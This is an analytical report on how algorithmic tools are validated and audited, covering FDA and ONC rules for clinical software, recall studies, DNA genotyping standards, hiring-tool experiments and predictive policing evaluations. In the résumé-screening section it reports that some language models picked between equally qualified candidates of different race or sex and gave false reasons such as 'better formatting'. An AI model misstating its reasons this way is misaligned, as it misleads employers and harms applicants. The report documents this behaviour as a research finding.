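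4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The collapsed-lung tool fails the first condition and needs clearance. Drug allergy alerts and lists of treatment options usually don't. Other cases are less clear. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's current guidance, software that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from established data such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt. If the software predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs, it is a device.

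The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026 when it reissued its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A developer therefore has to judge for itself whether its software's single answer is the only reasonable one, although much of a function audit would test whether that answer is right.

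The change had a reasonable motive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version held back useful software and added conditions that Congress hadn't written. It would also be silly to make developers pad a list with bad options just to avoid regulation.

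The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. This is sensible for an allergy alert, since the doctor can look up the allergy. It is less reassuring for a risk score, because a doctor who sees that the software counted a patient's age and blood pressure still can't tell whether people with that score fall ill at the predicted rate. Checking the rate takes data on thousands of other patients.

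JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day after issuing the new guidance. The withdrawal doesn't change the legal requirements for devices, but it leaves developers with one fewer official explanation of how to meet them.

### Disclosure rules for tools in health records

Hospitals get many predictive tools, such as the sepsis warning from the records company Epic, as part of their electronic health-record software. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These "model cards" cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The rule doesn't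 set a minimum level of performance, but it lets hospitals see what evidence there is.

In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes both the requirement for model cards and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

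ONC proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and eventually dropped 14, but it still removed the model card requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most of the public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

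That objection seems right. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a validation summary, so low use of the cards at the bedside is poor evidence that they were useless to a purchasing committee. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and large ones probably will. Small ones have less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal protection. Federal oversight of those tools will be much like New York City's hiring law, which addresses discrimination but not whether the tools work.

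### What the public files contain

Researchers outside the FDA usually study devices through the summaries the agency publishes. Alshahrani recounts that by 2021, Wu and colleagues had found that most evaluations of medical AI were retrospective and single-site. Later reviews covered many more devices and found similar weaknesses.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 368 (53%) had a summary that described any part of a study. For 305 devices, the summary stated how the developer had collected its data, and for 83% of those the data were entirely retrospective, such as stored images. Where the summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Six devices had been tested in a randomised trial.

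The summaries contained even less about whether the tools worked for different groups of patients. Only 31 of the 691 included the demographics of the study participants. The FDA asks about function, but most of these files would be of little help to a hospital auditing a tool for harm.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 review, examined 903 devices. In its data, which other researchers later reused, 505 devices had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the public record was unclear for the other 180. Developers may have given the FDA evidence that never became public, a caveat that appears in the review and applies to all this research. A device with no published validation may therefore have been validated, but doctors can't examine that validation before they rely on the device.

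Evidence that patients do better is much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. The search linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed trials that didn't name the commercial product. Doctors can also learn something about a device that has no trial of its own from studies of similar tools, such as the breast-screening trials. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher before such evidence was normal.

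### Recalls and monitoring after clearance

If weak testing lets bad devices through, recalls should be more frequent. Lee and colleagues checked this for 950 AI devices using recall records from November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, a failure of function that accounted for 109 events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

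Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues counted a test on stored data as validation, so the public summaries for this group didn't report even a test of that kind. The analysis accounted for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty.

It didn't account for whether the device included hardware, which matters a lot. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can overheat or come loose as well as misread an image.

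Ren and colleagues used the data on the 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024. Without adjustment, the pattern looks much like the earlier one:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference was much smaller after adjustment for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. These estimates were uncertain enough that the real difference could be zero or favour devices without studies. But the model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after clearance. If poor testing causes those problems, adjusting for them hides part of its effect on recalls.

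Together, the two studies make it plausible that untested devices fail more often, but they don't show how much testing would help. Recalls are also a crude measure of whether a device works. A manufacturer recalls a device after somebody notices a fault, so a tool that misses tumours won't be recalled if the hospitals using it never check its results. Listed companies sold 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more customers, who find more faults.

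The reporting systems that are supposed to catch such faults contain little about AI. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the 903 devices. Manufacturers nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all recalled devices. So the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device works. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used the device, which a developer is unlikely to discover by running software on stored images.

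### The case for lighter evidence

Defenders of the FDA's approach usually argue that evidence should be proportionate to risk. The three routes already follow this principle, since high-risk devices need premarket approval. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, with AI built in. If the AI only measures an organ or removes noise from an image, comparing its output with a correct measurement or a clean image tests most of its stated function, so a trial with thousands of patients would waste money.

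Trials also take time, and patients might miss out on a useful tool in the meantime. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of the research, found that clinical validation is slow and expensive because it requires planning, data collection and expertise. With more than 300 authorisations a year, there might not be enough hospitals willing to run a trial for each. ONC makes a similar case for cutting its own rules. It expects *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text of HTI-5, to bring more competitors into the market and give doctors and hospitals more choice.

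These are good reasons not to demand a trial of everything, but they don't justify treating a test on stored images as proof of a larger claim. Accurate measurements are enough evidence for a company that says its software measures the heart accurately, but a company that says its alerts save lives should have evidence about patient survival. The FDA mostly scales its demands to the harm a device could do, which leaves room for ambitious claims about low-risk products. More choice helps hospitals only if they can tell good tools from bad ones, which will be harder without the model cards.

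Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which some clearances would expire unless the developer supplied confirmatory data. Patients would get early access, and the developer would have a reason to study how the product performed after clearance. The FDA would have to be willing to take a popular product off the market if the developer didn't supply the data.

### DNA software and the standard ASB 018

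FDA staff at least review a developer's evidence before clearing a device. In forensic science, the laboratory that wants to use the software is responsible for validating it, and the first outsider to question the results may be a defence lawyer.

Probabilistic genotyping software analyses DNA samples that are too mixed or too faint to read easily. Suppose a swab from a door handle contains DNA from three people. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number, along with the suspect's DNA profile. The software then compares two explanations, for example that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA, or that three strangers did. If it reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that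 it has featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five validation reports on STRmix, totaling over 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and the others from laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach, Florida. The researchers listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and looked in each report for a passage that could count as doing it, choosing the most lenient reading of ambiguous requirements. They then inferred the standard's broader aims from its text and official factsheet.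 All five reports could pass as compliant but fell short of those aims.

The wording explains how both could be true:

| Aim of the standard | Wording that weakens it | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Labs must "address" accuracy and, in a separate requirement, evaluate user inputs | Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number of contributors |
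| Compare results with limits set in advance | "Predetermined specifications" appear only in a definition | Maryland called false negative rates of up to 16% "as expected" |
| Test enough samples | Labs must perform "sufficient" studies, with no criterion | Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, New York on eight samples |
| Restrict the software to DNA samples it handles well | "Limitations" has no definition, and labs don't have to list any | No laboratory set limits by type of sample |
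| Let outsiders check the work | Detailed records are "incumbent upon" labs, a phrase weaker than "shall" | Reports described samples vaguely, as "varying" in their amounts of DNA |

The first row matters most in practice, because analysts often miscount contributors. In New York's 2021 validation, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of those mistakes led the software to exclude people whose DNA was in the sample. If a laboratory enters the true number during validation, it doesn't test the effect of these mistakes, which can still occur in casework. The New York laboratory also claimed in its report that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain wrong results, but it hadn't tested whether analysts do.

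Some laboratories may not have done the validation themselves. According to a memo in Colorado's report, ESR, the developer, had submitted the summary and data files. The standard requires the laboratory to validate its system but doesn't specify which parts of the work it must do itself.

These five reports support only limited conclusions. Jin and colleagues expected about 100 such reports to exist, but found only these in the public repository they used. Only Maryland's claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five are older than the standard. An accreditor might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it unusually well but may have a stake in the argument. The comparison therefore can't show how many laboratories do poor validations, but the older reports suggest that laboratories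 could meet the standard without changing what they already did.

Validation can affect what evidence courts admit when a laboratory sets clear limits. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. Even the weaker reports can be useful, since a defence lawyer can ask about Maryland's error rates in court.

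A bad audit of whether a system works can be worse than none if a judge takes it as proof and stops asking questions. ASB 018 is weak because it relies on vague verbs such as "address" and "consider", which would weaken any test. The EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is similarly vague.

Jin and colleagues want a standard that lets each laboratory choose its own error threshold, rather than one that imposes the same rate on all of them. Each laboratory would have to write its threshold down in a form that the software could fail to meet. It would also have to state which kinds of sample it plans to analyse and who will carry out each part of the test. They recommend involving defence lawyers in drafting the standard, because laboratories prefer rules that fit their existing habits. Under such a standard, Maryland's laboratory would have had to decide before testing whether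 a false negative rate of 16% was acceptable and, if it wasn't, stop using the software on the samples that produced it.

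## Outside experiments on hiring tools

Outsiders usually can't see a vendor's validation studies or an employer's personnel files, but anyone who can buy a subscription or take an interview can experiment on a hiring tool. They change an application in a way that has nothing to do with the job and see whether the score changes.

### What a changed score can show

Suppose an applicant sends the call-centre company the same résumé twice, once as a PDF and once as plain text. The software rates her patience at 60 from the PDF and 30 from the plain text. Her patience hasn't changed, so at least one of the scores is wrong, and the company can't tell which.

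Psychologists often treat a test score as a true value plus random error. Under that model, a score's correlation with anything else, including job performance, can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If many applicants' PDF and plain-text scores correlate at 0.25, neither score can correlate above 0.5 with performance. Instability therefore limits how valid a score can be, but a fairly unstable score could still predict something. Stability doesn't establish validity either, since a score that counts the letters in applicants' surnames would be perfectly stable and could predict nothing.

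An outsider can also run the opposite test by changing something that should matter a great deal and checking whether the score changes.

### Personality scores from Humantic AI and Crystal

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that estimate an applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers can use them to rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal personality. Both products score four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness) from a personality test called DiSC, which is "not recommended for pre-employment screening", according to DiSC's website. Crystal claimed an accuracy of 80% and Humantic AI claimed 80–100%, but neither explained how it had measured this.

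The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and scored different versions of each student's material. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which shows how closely a tool's two rankings of the same people match. They took their pass mark from a psychometrics textbook, which gives 0.90 as the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard. They also checked whether scores rose or fell overall, and how much each person's scores changed.

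The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | All above 0.98 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 (27 people) |
| Nothing, but scored again a month later | Identical | All above 0.96 |
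| The same person's LinkedIn profile 7–10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.82, if the scores followed bell curves and an employer interviewed the top 20% on dominance, about a third of the people it picked from PDFs would not be picked if everyone had sent plain text. Crystal gave two students a steadiness score of around 30 for plain text and 60 for a PDF, and the scores of two others changed in the opposite direction. A bias audit could easily miss errors like these, because they may affect men and women equally.

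The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is harder to interpret, because the two documents contain different information. But both products let an employer rank applicants scored from résumés against applicants scored from LinkedIn profiles, so the vendors were treating the two as interchangeable. Crystal's dominance scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.23. At that level, only about 30% of the people in the top fifth by résumé would also be in the top fifth by LinkedIn profile, compared with 20% by chance.

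The researchers also worked out why a LinkedIn link affected Humantic AI's results so much. When a résumé contained both a LinkedIn link and an email address, the software connected the two permanently. When the researchers then submitted a document containing only that email address, the software produced the same personality profile. In one case, it connected a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

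Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Four months passed between Humantic AI's scores for résumés with and without a link, and students may have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles over 7–10 months. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, but they can't rule out that the company changed its software. The sample was also small and narrow, and both companies have had five years to change their products, so the results are weak evidence about the current versions.

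Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could be considered a valid instrument. That is reasonable for a tool that helps decide who gets a job, although it depends on the 0.90 pass mark. They did not test whether the scores predicted job performance, and Crystal's scores could still predict it fairly well if the file-format result were the only problem. The much lower correlations between scores from résumés and scores from LinkedIn profiles are the stronger evidence against both products.

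One of the researchers took these results to New York City while it was still writing the rules for Local Law 144. Stoyanovich (2023), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, asked the city to expand the audits beyond bias to cover whether the tools work, but the city limited the audits to impact ratios.

### Bookshelves, glasses and an interview in German

In 2021, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested the Munich start-up Retorio's software, which estimated applicants' personalities from recorded video interviews. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the team made several hundred test clips. For some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. For others, producers digitally altered recordings of a more diverse group of people. The altered recordings are the better test, because an actress can't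 repeat a performance exactly.

According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated a man much more conscientious with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than in front of a plain wall. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect, though the software was supposed to analyse sound too.

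Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". This is probably true of many human interviewers, but Retorio promoted its product as more objective than they are, which makes this an odd defence. One of its founders later said in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* that he didn't know the details of the journalists' methods, and that the software assists recruiters and isn't "an automatic filter". A misleading score can still affect a recruiter's decision, though.

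Journalists at MIT Technology Review ran the opposite kind of test in 2021. They advertised a fake office job through two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and one of them, Hilke Schellmann, applied. (Schellmann also worked on the study of Humantic AI and Crystal.) In a normal phone interview with Curious Thing's software, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics and scored 6 out of 9. She scored 6 again when she repeated this, so the score was reliable but not valid as a measure of English.

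MyInterview's software rated the same German reading a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript rendered the German as nonsensical English about humidity and nematodes. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the algorithm had inferred her personality from her voice instead of her words. Fred Oswald, an industrial psychologist at Rice University, said that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality. Curious Thing's co-founder said nobody had tested that company's system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point".

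This single case shows that Curious Thing's software could give a passable English score to someone speaking German. One person's three or four interviews can't establish how often these tools go wrong, and few real applicants would answer in German, but the result suggests that nobody had tried a fairly obvious check. A researcher quoted in University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* made a similar complaint about such products, saying there was "little accountability" for how companies built or tested them.

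### Language models that read résumés

Since then, many employers have started using general-purpose language models to screen résumés. These models understand text far better than the older tools, so researchers can ask the harder question of whether a model picks the better candidate.

To answer it, they need pairs of candidates where the right choice is known. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made their own:

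1. They collected 186 real job adverts and listed the required and preferred qualifications in each.
2. They had a language model write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications.
3. They made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and a weaker one by removing one to three required ones.
4. They showed nine models pairs of these résumés in random order. A model could choose one or decline to choose.

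This table shows how often five of the nine chose the stronger résumé. The ranges are there because two different models wrote the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were refusals to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 96% of all pairs and declined to choose in nearly all the rest, so it picked the weaker candidate in well under 1%. If an employer passes the undecided cases to a recruiter, these refusals take up the recruiter's time but needn't lose anyone a job. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was more worrying because about two-thirds of its errors were wrong choices.

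The models were worse at recognising a tie. When two résumés had the same qualifications but indicated a different race or sex, most models picked one in more than 10% of cases. Some gave false reasons for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

These were leading models in 2025. Larger and newer models generally did better in the experiment, so the stronger ones released since then would probably do better still. But real résumés are messier, and when the researchers adapted some from Reddit, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. The test is also easier than hiring, because one candidate always has everything the other has and more. A recruiter usually has to choose between someone with more experience and someone with a better degree. A model can also match a résumé to an advert perfectly even if the qualifications in the advert don't predict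 who will do the job well.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, combined both kinds of test. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others, and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: the original with bullet points, a padded version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same occupation.

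The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but its verdict on a pair changed in 30% of comparisons when the presentation changed. Across the models, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. In a breakdown for one of the weaker models, jumbled layout caused the most changes, similar to Crystal's trouble with file formats.

These rates exaggerate the danger somewhat. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, and a change from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a changed verdict. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and Chen and Xiao didn't test any commercial screening product. Their most useful result may be that a simple keyword-matching program changed its verdict only 4% of the time but ranked the stronger candidate higher in just 49% of pairs. An auditor who tested only stability would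 have recommended that program over every language model in the study.

### Studies of bias and studies of who gets picked

Most experiments on AI résumé screening compare how models treat demographic groups. Castleman and colleagues cite six papers on biased outcomes in hiring and only two that measured accuracy, both among the six. Chen and Xiao list two recent studies of demographic bias and one of validity. Two reference lists aren't a census of the field, but like the law, they focus more on bias than on whether the tools work.

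A model's results can differ greatly between the two kinds of study. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at picking the stronger candidate, but when Castleman and colleagues had the models choose between equally qualified people, its selection rates were uneven, while GPT-5's were nearly equal. Overall, the models chose white men least often. An earlier study had found bias in the opposite direction, and the researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for it in training. If so, a bias result for one model may not reliably predict the result for the next.

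This method needs no hiring records, so auditors in New York City could use it to add a cheap, basic validity check to their impact ratios.

### Human ratings and later careers

Of the two earlier papers that measured accuracy, one compared models' scores with human ratings and the other checked whether models favoured people whom employers had already hired. Both treat past human judgement as the right answer, so they have the same weakness as a validity study based on supervisors' biased ratings. They also penalise a model for favouring a good candidate whom recruiters overlooked.

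*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to judge a hiring tool by its agreement with humans. As part of a larger field experiment, a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. The tool analyses only a transcript, so a bookshelf in the background can't affect the result. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, which looks mediocre next to the correlation of 0.66 among the recruiters themselves on 100 interviews that all four of them rated.

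A year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and recorded who had a new job or role, who had gone from unemployment to work, and who held a senior position. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores. This is surprising because its developer had trained it on human ratings of more than 125,000 interviews. One likely reason is that a model trained on so many ratings averages out individual raters' quirks. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their view of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for the rest.

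This is much better evidence than agreement with recruiters, but a new job shows that another employer liked the applicant, not that the applicant does good work. The employer may have liked how the applicant interviewed, which is roughly what the tool had measured. The researchers hadn't registered seniority as an outcome in advance, and some of the senior people may already have been senior when they applied.

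## Comparisons of predictions with outcomes in policing and hospitals

Journalists, city inspectors and hospital researchers have sometimes obtained a system's old predictions and checked them against what happened. This is the most direct test of whether a system predicts correctly in actual use. For police software the results were mostly poor or inconclusive, and a warning system used in hundreds of hospitals missed two-thirds of the cases it was supposed to find. But a raw hit rate can be misleading, partly because the police officers and doctors who act on predictions also create the records used to check them.

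### Crime forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. It gave police departments a daily list of areas to patrol, each about 500 feet by 500 feet.

The Markup, a news organisation, first examined the software for harm in 2021, working with Gizmodo. From predictions left on an unsecured server, the reporters found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 places. To test accuracy, they also needed to know which boxes officers had visited, because a patrol might scare off a burglar and make a correct prediction look wrong. Only Plainfield gave them enough of those records.

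The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how the reporters matched predictions to crimes:

1. They took the 23,760 predictions for Plainfield from 25 February to 18 December 2018 and removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit, which left 23,631.
2. They enlarged each box to 600 feet by 600 feet, to allow for imprecise addresses.
3. They counted a prediction as correct if the police had a report of the predicted type of crime inside the box during the right shift, which lasted more than 11 hours.

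Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%.

No predictor could have scored well on this measure, because the software made about 80 predictions a day while Plainfield had only 336 reports of the predicted crimes in almost ten months. Even if each of those crimes had matched exactly one prediction, more than 98% of the predictions would have been wrong.

Comparing the software's predictions with boxes placed at random would be a better test. The Markup didn't make this comparison, but it can be estimated roughly. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 of the enlarged boxes. The number of predictions and the length of the shifts then give the share of the city the boxes covered at any one time.

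| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Share of the city covered at any one time | About 2% | About 3% |

Randomly placed boxes would have matched about 2% of the robberies and assaults, so the software matched roughly seven times as many as chance would. It matched about twice as many burglaries as chance would, though eight matches are too few to be sure. The Markup's verdict, "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", seems fair for burglary but a little harsh for robbery and assault.

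Doing better than randomly chosen boxes isn't much of an achievement, though, because crime clusters in certain places. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. An officer who knew the worst blocks could also do better than random boxes, without any software. Nobody compared Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield with what such an officer would predict. In Elgin, Illinois, which had also used the software, the police chief wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

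Geolitica didn't respond to the findings. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police doubted that the software had helped to reduce crime. He said the department had rarely used it, "if at all", and had got rid of it for that reason. The software's first year had cost $20,500. Geolitica's website nevertheless quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who praised the software for predicting a robbery to within ten feet. With more than 23,000 predictions, a few such successes are likely by chance.

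### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago police tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence instead of where it would happen. The first version of their Strategic Subjects List, issued in March 2013, contained 426 people. A model scored people by their links to murder victims. A person had a direct link if they had been arrested with someone who was later murdered, and the model also counted indirect links through one other person. Police staff then adjusted the list and sent it to district commanders, who were supposed to prevent violence by or against the people on it.

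Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the research organisation RAND. Three people on the list were among the 405 murder victims in Chicago over the following year. The list therefore missed more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it weren't murdered. But murder is rare, so these figures also need a baseline:

| Group | People | Murdered within a year |
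|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 0.7% |
| Arrested before, with a link to a murder victim | 17,754 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, with no such link | 855,527 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 0.003% |

People on the list were more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as residents without a record, so the model had found a group in real danger. They were only about twice as likely to be murdered as other people with links to victims, and three deaths are too few to confirm even that difference. Shootings, which are more common, show a similar difference, with 6.8% of the people on the list shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with about 3% of the others with links.

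Saunders and colleagues mainly tested whether the list prevented violence. They compared the people on it with similar people who weren't, including some with equally high scores whom the police had left off. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered. They were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this result rests on nine arrests. The police explained that after a shooting, they looked through the list for possible suspects.

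This failure may have had more to do with the police than with the predictions, since even a correct prediction can't prevent a shooting if nobody knows how to act on it. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most simply told officers to contact the people on the list. In more than two-thirds of the police strategy presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

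The police, who were already using version 5, replied that the study concerned an early version that had since "evolved greatly" (Fortune, 2016). The model's developers said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a large improvement. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

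The inspector general called the scores "unreliable", meaning that they were an inadequate basis for police work, not that they failed a statistical test. The police didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019. By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because anyone arrested in the previous four years received one, even without a conviction. A gunshot victim who had never been arrested had no score. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, while the department's data identified 16% as gang members.

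The inspector general mostly asked whether the model worked, but didn't run its own test of the model's accuracy. The office didn't test for racial bias either, and only noted that the demographics of people with scores matched those of people arrested in Chicago. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the think tank R Street Institute, says Chicago ended the programme because of the inspector general's criticisms. The dates suggest that the loss of funding mattered at least as much. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant period ended and almost three months before the advisory came out. They had no plan for running the model without the grant, and its developers had never given them the algorithm.

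### Los Angeles couldn't tell whether PredPol worked

The Los Angeles police began using PredPol in 2011 and came to rely on it to predict car thefts and thefts from cars. In 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, asked the inspector general to review the department's predictive policing, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The city's police commission then ordered a review of PredPol and of LASER, a separate programme that targeted places and people.

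The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, cited an earlier controlled trial with favourable results, but the inspector general couldn't establish whether PredPol was reducing crime. Officers' recorded time in the boxes where PredPol predicted crime rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3%. But the department's two systems for recording that time gave very different totals. For the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours and the other 901. For Harbor, the first showed 9 hours and the second 373.

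Many of the recorded visits probably weren't patrols. In January 2019, 74% of the 24,247 visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests that officers were driving through. The box with the most visits, 458 in a month, contained a police facility. LASER had the same problem on a larger scale, since up to a third of the time police spent in its zones came from cars parked at police facilities. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the LASER zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of the 13 areas the inspector general compared, which is about what would be expected by chance.

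The commission had asked whether the programmes worked and whether they caused harm. For PredPol, the inspector general looked at how much time police spent in each place and found that the most-visited boxes were mainly in business areas. The office didn't compare the effects on different racial groups itself, but it cited a study of the earlier trial that had found no significant difference in the share of arrests involving minorities. It recommended independent evaluations of each programme.

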